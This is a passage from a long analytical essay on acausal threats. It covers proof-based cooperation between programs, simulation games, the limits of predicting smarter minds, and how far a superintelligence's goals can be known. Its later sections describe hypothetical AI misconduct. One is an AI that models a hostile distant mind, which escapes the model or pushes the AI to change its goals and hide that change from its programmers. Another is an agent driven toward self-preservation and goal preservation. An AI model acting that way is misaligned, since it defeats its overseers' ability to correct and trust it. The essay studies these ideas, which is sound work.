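Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The result doesn't depend on the programming language, and the two programs can search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues also describe a version that stops after checking every proof up to a certain length, which still works if the limit is high enough. Critch (2016) proved a form of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld explained in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that the two programs' limits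 don't have to be equal.

This is probably the best support for the view that an outline is enough. The proof uses only one fact about each program, the rule in step 1. Either program could have a billion other lines of code for weather forecasting or chess, and the proof would be the same as long as they didn't change that rule. A human could follow the proof without understanding any of the other code.

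Someone still has to establish step 1. Barasz and colleagues do this "by inspection", meaning that they read the code. They can tell that the billion other lines do not affect the rule because they can read those lines, or because the program's author wrote the rule so that nothing else could interfere with it. The argument requires little information about the opponent, but that information has to be accurate, and it includes the claim that the rest of the opponent's code does not affect the rule.

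Small changes to the outline can also reverse the outcome. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the logic doesn't depend on cooperation being the good option. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, two copies of it will prove mutual defection by the same four steps. Someone who knew only that a machine "acts on proofs about what I will do" couldn't tell which of these programs it was.

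### A program that checks whether it matters

FairBot has a weakness that bears directly on threats, which is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It would get a higher payoff by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot.

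In Yudkowsky's comparison between threats and the prisoner's dilemma, carrying out a punishment corresponds to cooperating, and bluffing corresponds to defecting. A threatener built like PrudentBot would follow through only if it could prove that its target would give in to it and would refuse a bluffer such as DefectBot. A person who can't tell the two programs apart has to treat them alike. If she gives in to both, PrudentBot can't prove that she would refuse a bluffer, and if she refuses both, it can't prove that she would give in to it. In either case it defects, which here means bluffing. Barasz and colleagues don't discuss threats, but their program gives the bluffing argument an exact form. An outline would be enough only if it let a person tell these two programs apart, so that her choice depended on what the threatener would really do.

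Someone who would give in out of fear, whether or not the threatener meant to carry out the threat, resembles CooperateBot, and a careful threatener would have no reason to do more than bluff. A threatener could be built like FairBot, so that it doesn't check for this, but it would give up gains that a calculating agent would want.

### When one player can pay to simulate the other

A simulation can replace a proof if it is affordable. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its example, a saver is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. The company could instead have the AI fake a malfunction and take everything. To win her trust, the company shares part of the AI's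 source code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what it would do. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with the saver's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Saver trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Saver walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Saver simulates it, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the simulation, the company defects with high probability and the saver walks out. When she can simulate, that outcome is still possible, but so is a better one in which both players randomise. The company defects 7% of the time, so simulating saves her $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. If she trusted blindly more often, the company would make more by defecting than by cooperating. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

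If the price of simulation changes, the saver still simulates five times in six, and only the company's behavior changes. At $15,000, the company would defect 15% of the time. Above $20,000, the cooperative outcome disappears and she walks out. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation costs too much, nobody uses it and the game is the same as if it weren't available. A target who would need a brain the size of a planet to simulate her threatener is far past that threshold.

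A superintelligence could presumably simulate a person much more easily. According to the same paper, when the act of simulating itself benefits a player, that player always simulates. The other player then in effect moves first, because the simulator sees her choice and adapts to it. A person might therefore benefit from being perfectly predictable to a superintelligence. If it foresaw that she would refuse, it would choose the response to her refusal that was best for itself, and punishing her would usually be a waste.

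This doesn't settle the matter, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best response. They exclude threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. Acausal threats are of this kind. They also show that simulation helps only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that it leaves both players worse off in some other games.

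Another of their assumptions counts against the view that an outline is enough. They assume that the AI in the example either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate in the programmer's sandbox and take the money in reality. The saver can learn from only part of the AI's code because that part is genuine and includes whatever determines the AI's choice, whereas a person imagining a superintelligence makes that part up herself.

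### From programs to people

Oesterheld doubts that this work describes individual humans very literally. He told Filan that he might have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but he has no source code to read or run. He sees a closer match in institutions, which have laws and constitutions that outsiders can read. He compares a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in a country's source code. People respond to such rules without studying the rest of the government. An outline can therefore be enough when the agent has published it and others can see whether the agent keeps to it, but a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet hasn't published one.

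One programming contest suggests that players who rely on superficial features of each other's code can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winning program included such words and defected anyway. The other programs were checking for a sign of cooperation that an uncooperative program could easily display.

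The mathematics also relies on proofs, while humans mostly have uncertain beliefs. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), in a workshop version of the research on FairBot, describe full access to source code as a "limiting case" of the information that real agents have about each other. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for good but imperfect beliefs, and said that the results may or may not hold for such beliefs. The wiki page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a version of the lemma that handles probabilities as only a possibility. This could matter a great deal, because agreements based on Löb's theorem are fragile in some respects. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that changing the strength of the participants' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate, even when one would be confident in both systems.

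Even with a theory of approximate proofs, a person still wouldn't know which agent her proof was about. Suppose she imagines a program called Punisher that punishes everyone who refuses it. She can prove in one line that Punisher punishes people who refuse, but this valid proof doesn't make anyone more likely to build Punisher. FairBot avoids this problem because it starts with its opponent's actual code, so whatever it proves is about that opponent. A person who starts with a description has to establish empirically that some real machine fits it, because logic alone can't show that.

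The April 2026 post answers that the threatener can be any member of a very large class of minds that consider the same argument, not necessarily a particular machine the person has identified, and that a sentence or two is enough to define this class. Many superintelligences probably would consider Roko's argument at some point, if only because it is in the written record. But a mind can consider an argument without acting on it. A chess program, for example, examines many lines of play in which it gives up its queen but plays very few of them.

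### Reasoning that the machine runs and then ignores

The post itself raises this difficulty. A superintelligence could run the human's reasoning in an isolated part of its mind, as a programmer runs untrusted code in a sandbox. It would conclude there that punishing people makes sense, but could then discard that conclusion and punish nobody. The person would have reproduced part of the machine's thinking, but not the part that controls its behaviour.

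The author gives three answers. First, once the person recognises that the isolated reasoning doesn't control the machine, the trick no longer works on her. Second, the author finds it plausible that a machine couldn't entertain so simple an idea without being logically connected to a human who had the same thought. The third and most developed answer depends on decision theory. A threatener that only wanted to leave evidence of a threat could perhaps run the reasoning and ignore it. Under logical decision theory, however, the same reasoning determines both what the human thinks would be rational for the machine and what really would be rational for it. If the machine can consistently discard the conclusion, the human was wrong to think the argument was sound.

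That last step is correct, but accepting it means accepting the critic's claim that the human is mistaken and can't tell. Whether "punish those who refuse" is a sound conclusion for a particular machine depends on what else it wants and knows, including whether it has a better option. The post avoids this problem by defining the threatener so that no countervailing reason stops it from adopting the policy. An outline is then enough, but only because the definition assumes that nothing outside the outline would change the conclusion.

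The bluffing argument is an objection to the first answer. The machine would have a reason to let the isolated reasoning control its behaviour only if the person could tell whether it did and would give in to a real threat.

The claim about logical connection deserves more weight, since two computations can agree without any signal passing between them. But two machines could both run the human's argument in full, with one acting on the result and the other discarding it. Her reasoning is connected equally well to the sandboxed computation in each, so she can't tell from it which machine exists. The machines differ in a line of code outside the argument they share with her. She would need some reason to believe that superintelligences tend to be of the first kind, and an account of the shared argument doesn't provide one.

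### AI systems as the ones who do the modelling

AI systems might one day be able to do the modelling that humans can't. They have source code and can read one another's if their owners allow it. Oesterheld regards programs that read each other's code as quite a literal model of how such systems could interact. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with Yudkowsky that extortion of humans by AI systems probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". The argument that humans can't do the modelling wouldn't apply to an AI that could, whether or not its goals matched those of its makers. The commenter thought a full understanding would require solving philosophical problems that humans probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

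Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, had already advised developers not to let an AI think about alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences unless they were extremely confident in the AI's values and robustness. An AI that modelled a hostile mind in enough detail might in effect be running that mind, which could then find a way out of the model. The AI might also conclude that it was probably in a simulation controlled by the other mind, or that the distant mind would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals and hid the change from its programmers. Modelling an alien civilisation could also create conscious beings inside the AI and harm them. The entry recommends designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens at all, although it acknowledges that such an AI would naturally come to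 the subject, for example when considering why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations.

A sceptic replying on the same page finds this concern unconvincing. The sceptic argues that it would matter only if AI development were going so slowly that speculating about aliens had become the best way to build a powerful system. On this view, an AI with that much computing power would think about its own thinking anyway, so developers would have to make sure it judged its own robustness correctly, whatever it thought about. The sceptic adds that researchers who raise strange-sounding concerns should meet a high standard of evidence, because otherwise nobody will listen to the valid ones.

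The answer to this reply describes a more specific case. Suppose developers have built an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous, and have made it safe by giving it goals that lead it to use only a fraction of that power. If it modelled a hostile mind without such limits, it would contain a mind smaller than itself but unrestrained. The safety of the design would then depend on what the AI happened to think about. The answer comes with the caveat that this isn't a problem to lead with when talking to people who already have trouble taking the subject seriously.

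A companion entry, Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, describes the simulation scenario. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of a local AI, so that the local AI couldn't tell whether it was a copy. If the local AI's goals referred to the causes of its experiences, such as the programmers behind the keystrokes it receives, the superintelligence might be able to redirect those goals. According to the entry, the superintelligence would rather have the AI expect these copies than use resources to make them. A participant in the discussion later suggested that if the local AI were good enough at detecting such bluffs, the superintelligence would have a reason to make the copies after all. This is the same relation between tracking and follow-through, with an AI in place of the human.

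Another participant, evidently Paul Christiano, since he asks that the problem not bear his name, thought it "pretty futile" to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. He was more optimistic about ordinary safeguards. If an AI made only a few mistakes because it believed it was in a simulation, people could correct them, provided that a few mistakes couldn't cause a disaster. If it was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation and made tens of thousands of mistakes, he would call that a failure to learn, because after the hundredth wrong prediction it should have noticed that it wasn't in one. The reply was that the belief might be true. If a distant mind really ran millions of copies of the AI, most of them would be right to believe they were in a simulation, and a method that removes only false beliefs would leave that belief in place.

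FairBot has its opponent's code, but nobody can give an AI the code of a distant or unbuilt superintelligence. Even with enormous computing power, the AI would have to infer what such minds do from general principles, as a human does, only much better. It might or might not do this well enough for a real threat to be worthwhile. But according to the companion entry, the immediate harm comes from the local AI's own model of the distant mind. An AI that trusted a bad model could change its goals in response to a threat that nobody was making. A person can make the same mistake by paying a bluffer, but she doesn't usually control systems that everyone else depends on.

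## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than one's own?

Both sides of the debate about acausal threats rely on predictions of what a superintelligence would do, and there is a general reason to expect such predictions to be difficult. If you could predict a chess program's move in every position, you could play at least as well as the program by making the same moves. A player weaker than the program therefore can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they could, so they had to give up predicting its moves without a machine's help.

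The principle takes its name from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but can't give the character thoughts the author is unable to have.

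Vinge's principle shows only that a weaker player can't foresee every move of a stronger one in time to use the prediction. She may still foresee many of them, such as an obvious recapture, and can put reasonable odds on the rest. She can also answer some yes-or-no questions about the stronger player, such as whether Deep Blue will resign a game it is winning. Whether a superintelligence would punish someone who refused it is a yes-or-no question too, so Vinge's principle alone doesn't show that we can't answer it.

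### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty is being unsure of a smarter agent's moves but confident of their result. Arbital illustrates it with an imaginary chess program. Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before every turn. If there are 20 such moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. Now suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the probabilities she would have written down for Deep Blue. In any given position, she has the same expectations about both programs' next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

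A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose that on each turn two moves look plausible, one of them is a serious mistake, and she is 70% sure which is better. She therefore gives the move she favors a 70% probability for both programs. Suppose also that Deep Blue always plays the better move. RandomBlue plays it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it makes a serious mistake on 42% of its turns. If the turns are independent, its chance of playing 40 turns without a serious mistake is less than one in a billion.

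An unexpected move should also change her forecast differently depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should become more pessimistic about her chances, because it rated that move above all the others, including the one she expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she can attribute it to the random draw and expect to win sooner. Arbital notes that her beliefs about the two games can differ this way only because she lacks the computing power to work out everything her forecasts imply.

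Her confidence that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing its goal. Its programmers knew the goal because they had built it to win chess games. Arbital adds that we could recognise some signs of intelligence without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. This inference relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

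If a superintelligence punished people to influence them, the punishment would be like a move in chess, and whatever it hoped to gain would be like the result of the game. Someone who knew that it wanted to control a galaxy could expect it to be good at gaining that control. But she would have no more reason to expect a particular threat than to expect Deep Blue to attack with a particular knight. Either prediction might be right, but it would need separate support. An agent that valued punishing people for its own sake would be an exception, because the punishment would then be part of the result.

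### Small games and open-ended ones

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to games that a human can already play perfectly. A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe could at best draw against someone who knew the basic strategy, and that person could work out which of its moves would lose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that this is true only if the superintelligence is limited to moves on the board. If it could reach the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its options would then include actions in the real world, which is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe.

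The principle applies most strongly in what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls rich domains, where more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because anyone can explore every possible move. A problem also isn't rich if it has one excellent solution that nobody can find and many others that are equally poor. A superintelligence might do no better at such a problem than a human.

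In a rich domain, a smarter agent may use facts that we don't know. Arbital gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. If someone showed them a drawing of an air conditioner without explaining or running it, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, let alone predict that somebody would build one.

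Arbital counts human psychology as a rich domain, and a superintelligence would have more ways to influence people than a human could think of. Threats come easily to mind because humans make them to each other. But a person who concludes that a threat would be the superintelligence's best option has compared threats only with the alternatives she could think of, and she can't tell how a threat would rank among all the options the superintelligence has. Surprising behaviour doesn't prove great intelligence, though, because a program that searches among options humans rarely consider can surprise them while being worse than they are at the task.

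### What strong players can foresee

Some of this can be measured in chess, where programs have played better than any human for decades. Someone guessing such a program's next move would mostly look for the best move she could find. So how often strong players choose the program's preferred move roughly indicates how often they could predict it.

A stronger chess player is easier to predict when the position leaves it little choice. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) had four engines analyse 726,120 moves from 10,317 tournament games played between 2010 and 2012. To compare styles of play, they used a statistical model that estimates how often players of a given strength will choose the engine's preferred move. The estimate is much higher when only one move avoids a quick defeat or preserves an advantage, so they use it to measure how forcing a position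 is. They found that humans tend to steer games towards positions with fewer reasonable moves than computers playing each other do. A superintelligence with vast resources would presumably have a great deal of choice, and so be harder to predict.

These engines searched only deeply enough to play at about the level of the best humans. A study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, gives some idea of what happens when the gap is larger. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that an earlier, weaker version could learn from examples, then discarded any that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

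Schut and colleagues turned the remaining patterns into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. The four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 patterns, the same on three and worse on two.

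The first result, 25%, comes from positions chosen to be difficult, so it is not a general rate of agreement. Schut and colleagues picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They describe the improvement as only a proof of concept, since there were just four players, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the teaching may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Still, the results suggest that some of a stronger mind's thinking can be taught to weaker ones. But the grandmasters needed to study AlphaZero's own solutions, which would not be possible with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they still missed more than half of the new moves.

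### Steps of "he thinks that I think"

Trying to predict a threat can change it, unlike a chess position, because what the threatener does depends on what it expects the target to do, which depends on what the target expects of it. Economists have studied how far people follow such chains with a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked 100, the best choice would be about 67, so no one should pick anything higher. If everyone realises this, no one should go above 45, and so on until the only consistent choice is zero.

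In experiments, the average choice is typically between 20 and 35. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by supposing that players take different numbers of reasoning steps. Players who take no steps choose at random. Players who take one step choose the best response to random choices. Players who take more steps respond to a mix of everyone who takes fewer steps than they do, and they estimate the proportions in that mix roughly correctly, but they ignore anyone who takes as many steps or more. The shares of players taking each number of steps follow a Poisson distribution, which is determined entirely by its average. With an average of 1.5 steps, the model gives the following results for a large group.

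| Steps taken | Share of players | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7% | About 22 or 23 |

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. In the number contest, they estimated an average of 1.0 steps for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Higher stakes seemed to make people reason further. In an interview with Caltech, Camerer simplified the finding, saying that people usually take just one step.

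An acausal threat appears to require at least three steps of reasoning, since the target has to consider how the threatener will act on its prediction of her, which in turn depends on what she predicts about it. Few people would get that far unprompted. However, Roko's argument lays out the steps for its readers, and the experiments don't show that people can't follow such reasoning once someone explains it. Camerer and colleagues note that asking players what they expect others to do sometimes makes them think further. When the same group plays repeatedly, its average choice moves close to zero.

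Taking more steps of reasoning also doesn't necessarily make someone harder to predict. In the model, a player who took a thousand steps would choose almost the same number as one who took five, because both would respond to nearly the same mixture of ordinary players. If a superintelligence differed from us only in how many steps it took, a careful person might predict it fairly well in a game this simple.

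The model's assumption that people ignore deeper thinkers is more troubling for anyone trying to model a superintelligence. Camerer and colleagues adopted it partly because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. They also found that their model fitted five sets of data better than a version in which players recognise that others think as far as they do. The experiments suggest that people develop their strategic habits by predicting players they consider shallower than themselves. Those habits are of little use for predicting a superintelligence, even to someone who knows it would think further than she does.

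A superintelligence might also use concepts that we don't have. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls the resulting situation "asymmetric understanding", in which one side can anticipate the other but is repeatedly misread, because its actions don't fit the other side's concepts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Professional commentators initially took the move, the 37th of the pair's second game, for a mistake and understood its value only later. Brunnermeier argues that if AlphaGo had merely looked a few steps further using familiar ideas about Go, experts would have recognised the point of the move as soon as they traced its consequences.

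### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Assuming that a superintelligence is perfectly rational doesn't always avoid these difficulties, because in many games rationality doesn't narrow down what a player might do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of research on how people reason in games, discusses players who all know that everyone is rational, know that everyone knows it, and so on. It describes even these players' behaviour in many games as "completely unrestricted", because each possible choice is a sensible response to some belief that a rational player could hold.

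Watching the other player doesn't always help predict what they will do. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) use a version of matching pennies in which A and B each show heads or tails once a day. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. The loser buys the winner a prize that depends on which sides they showed: an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like these prizes but not how much the other does.

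Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and so chooses tails. If B is good at predicting A, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Two good predictors can't both be certain what they will do, so at least one of them must be choosing at random. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads, the values she places on cones, chips, coke and milkshakes must make her two options exactly equal at that probability. Those values could lie anywhere in a continuous range, but only a finite number of predictions are possible after a given number of rounds. The probability of an exact match is therefore zero, and at least one player must be predicting badly.

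This version of the argument assumes the players ignore the future effects of their choices, but Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead. They assume the players are perfectly rational, have fixed preferences hidden from each other, and learn only from each other's actions in a game repeated forever. They show that in some games, at least one player will never learn to predict the other, whatever beliefs the players start with and however they learn. In their manuscript, they conclude that someone predicts badly in almost every round. In the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, they claim only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time".

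Neither player needs to be smarter than the other for this to happen, so the obstacle is different from Vinge's principle. Some things about the players are still predictable. If each responds only to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies settle down, and an outside observer could forecast them. Foster and Young also describe an earlier result by Kalai and Lehrer, who showed that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. A person may be unable to meet this condition with a superintelligence, since she can't give a specific probability to a strategy she has never thought of.

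The result has only limited relevance to acausal threats. It is about games like matching pennies, where each side gains by outguessing the other. A threatener choosing between punishing and bluffing isn't in that position, because it has no reason to do anything but bluff when tracking is zero. Foster and Young's players also can't read each other's source code, unlike the programs that cooperate by finding proofs. Their theorem does show that two players can be perfectly rational and observe each other endlessly, yet still be unable to predict each other.

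### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds are universal explainers, meaning that people could in principle understand anything that can be explained. In his view, a superintelligence might think much faster and remember much more, but it couldn't have explanations that people could never understand. His argument draws on the idea from computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. If he is right, humans could in principle understand any mind, however advanced.

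A reader commenting on Arbital's page about Vinge's principle raised the related objection that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations on paper. The reader accepted that this would take too long to be feasible, but wondered whether Deep Blue should then count as more intelligent or merely faster.

Suppose an engine examines 100 million positions a second and a person evaluates one a minute without resting. She would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of the engine's work, and about 34,000 years to predict a move the engine had thought about for three minutes. Even then, she might only have followed instructions without learning why the move was good. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so being able to work through the calculation on paper supports it less than it first seems to.

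The evidence from games supports Deutsch more. Commentators came to understand AlphaGo's strange move, and grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero. There is no obvious reason why an 11th-century student couldn't have learned how an air conditioner works, given a good teacher and enough time. But in all these cases, people understood a solution that had already been found, while Vinge's principle is about predicting it beforehand. Deutsch could be right about what humans can eventually understand, but that wouldn't help a target foresee what a superintelligence will do.

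His view implies that the limits are practical and could change, especially if people use machines. Regan and colleagues studied tournament finals from 2007 and 2008 in which humans could consult engines but made the final decisions. They rated these teams' play at about 3106, compared with 2985 for top engines of the period playing alone. The gap shrank to 56 points when they excluded moves after the 60th, and engines playing alone had largely caught up by 2013. People with the right tools can therefore go well beyond their unaided ability. But these teams could consult engines roughly as strong as those they faced, whereas a person thinking about a superintelligence today has nothing comparable.

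### A queen and a pawn

The LessWrong user who asked in January 2026 for a reason not to worry thought many of the replies were versions of the same argument from ignorance. He objected that even though we can't predict the exact moves of chess engines like AlphaZero or Stockfish, we still have some idea whether they are more likely to sacrifice a pawn or a queen, other things being equal. By analogy, he thought people might know something useful about what a superintelligence would want from them, even if they couldn't predict its detailed plans.

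Another participant replied that chess is a special case because humans have a good theory of it and a lot of experience with it, and we have neither for acausal bargaining. The participant added that a superintelligence might have gone through the equivalent of millions of years of history, including several revolutions in how it understood reality. The user answered that humans don't have a good theory of chess at Stockfish's level either, and that we can tell Stockfish will value a queen above a pawn because the rules are simple and we know them.

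A chess queen can move any distance in a straight line, including diagonally, while a pawn usually moves one square forward. Since the rules also define winning, anyone can see that a queen is normally more useful than a pawn, however well the opponent plays. Some evidence also suggests that stronger minds arrive at familiar ideas when they face the same rules. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be identified in its network.

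However, the preference for queens isn't enough to predict an engine's move in a particular position. In one of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave to the grandmasters, AlphaZero's plan includes giving up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The sacrifice works because AlphaZero has already provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn one square, and it would lose without that pawn move. A person who knew only the usual values of the pieces would predict the wrong move in a case like this, where the engine calculates further ahead than she does.

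Acausal bargaining lacks most of what makes the general inference about the queen safe.

| What we need to know | Chess | Acausal bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| The available moves | The rules list them all | A superintelligence may have options that nobody has thought of |
| The goal | The rules define it, and both players share that definition | Possible superintelligences may have very different goals |
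| How one side's choice bears on the other's | Players take turns and see every move | The answer depends on each side's decision theory, and philosophers disagree about which is right |
| Whether our predictions work | People can check them against a long record of games | Nobody has observed a case |

In acausal bargaining, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is as secure as any result in chess, and so is the arithmetic showing that a threatener gains nothing from real punishment when tracking is zero. But like the proof about the imaginary Punisher, these results don't show which real agents fit their assumptions. Chess doesn't have this problem, because all players accept the same pieces and the same definition of winning.

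The user's analogy is still a good answer to anyone who claims that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours. His opponent conceded that a superintelligence would probably want matter and energy and wouldn't exceed the speed of light. Like the prediction about the queen, those predictions depend on well-understood constraints that would apply to many different minds. To predict a threat in the same way, a person would need to know of a constraint that makes punishing people useful to many different superintelligences, even after they have considered alternatives that the person can't imagine.

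## How far can its goals be known in advance?

No rulebook defines a superintelligence's goal the way the rules of chess define winning. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could plan and predict far better than any human and care only about calculating more digits of pi.

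Bostrom also warns against assuming that machines would have human motives. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. People who imagine a vengeful machine may be making the same mistake if they have only asked what would make a human vengeful.

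Bostrom thinks people can predict something about a superintelligence's goals. They could reason from what its designers intended, from the human mind it was copied from, if there was one, or from the means that would serve almost any goal.

### What its makers intend

If designers can give a machine the goal they intend, and the machine keeps it, anyone who knows their intentions can predict that goal before the machine exists. Roko reasoned roughly this way when he inferred from humanity's considered values that his superintelligence would want to exist as early as possible. But a target who accepts this reasoning also has to ask whether those values would approve of punishing people who kept their savings. Designers who thought so could build something else, or nothing, as Roko recommended.

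Somebody might instead deliberately build a machine to punish people. Its goal would be fairly easy to predict, but its targets would learn of that goal from what the builders said and did, as with an ordinary threat.

This route requires knowing who will build the machine and whether they will succeed in giving it the goals they intend. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains one way they might fail. Developers might train a system by rewarding it for keeping users on a website, but the reward specifies only the result. The system may develop a complicated set of internal processes to achieve that result, and researchers disagree about whether these processes will amount to pursuing any single goal. Even a complete record of the training rewards might therefore not reveal what the system wants.

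Thorstad also cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many humanlike moral judgements. This suggests that a superintelligence would probably understand what people consider wrong. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because a system could describe a moral rule accurately without being inclined to follow it. Even if today's systems had good motives, the target of a threat could infer little from them about the motives of a far more capable machine that other people might build by other methods.

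### What it inherits from a human mind

A superintelligence might start as a whole brain emulation, a detailed digital copy of a particular person's brain. Bostrom suggests it might keep some of that person's motives even after its builders greatly increased its abilities.

The vengeful machine of popular imagination is most plausible in this case. Bostrom notes that members of a social species may resent free-riders and care about loyalty and reputation. A mind copied from a human could hold a grudge against people who hadn't helped to create it. If it punished them out of resentment, *r* would exceed *s* even with no tracking, because it wouldn't be trying to influence anybody.

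However, the target would have to guess whose brain had been copied. Few people wish they had been born 50 years earlier, and even fewer resent strangers for not bringing their parents together. A copied mind would presumably also inherit whatever sympathy and sense of proportion the original person had. Bostrom adds that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt the person's values. The prediction therefore becomes less reliable as the mind develops beyond the human it came from, and a superintelligence would have developed far beyond that human.

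### Means that serve almost any goal

The third route relies on instrumental convergence, so it doesn't require any knowledge of the builders or the final goal. Bostrom lists five means that would serve many different final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He expects this kind of prediction to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise which means would help them.

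Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a rough test that divides all the policies an agent could follow into two groups, such as those that involve transporting energy efficiently and those that don't. Efficient transport counts as convergent if the best policy the agent could find would fall into the first group for at least 90% of possible goals.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to keep existing, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can then act to achieve that goal later. Since software can make exact copies of itself, he thinks a software agent may care more about preserving its goals than about preserving any particular machine.

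His argument about resources is similar. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. But he also describes exceptions, such as an agent that starts late and finds that others have already claimed everything within reach. He says strategic considerations among several superintelligences could qualify his examples in ways that nobody fully understands. His view, like the one on Arbital, is that people can predict that an agent will pursue these means, but not which specific actions, such as threats, it will take to get them.

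### What the power-seeking theorems prove

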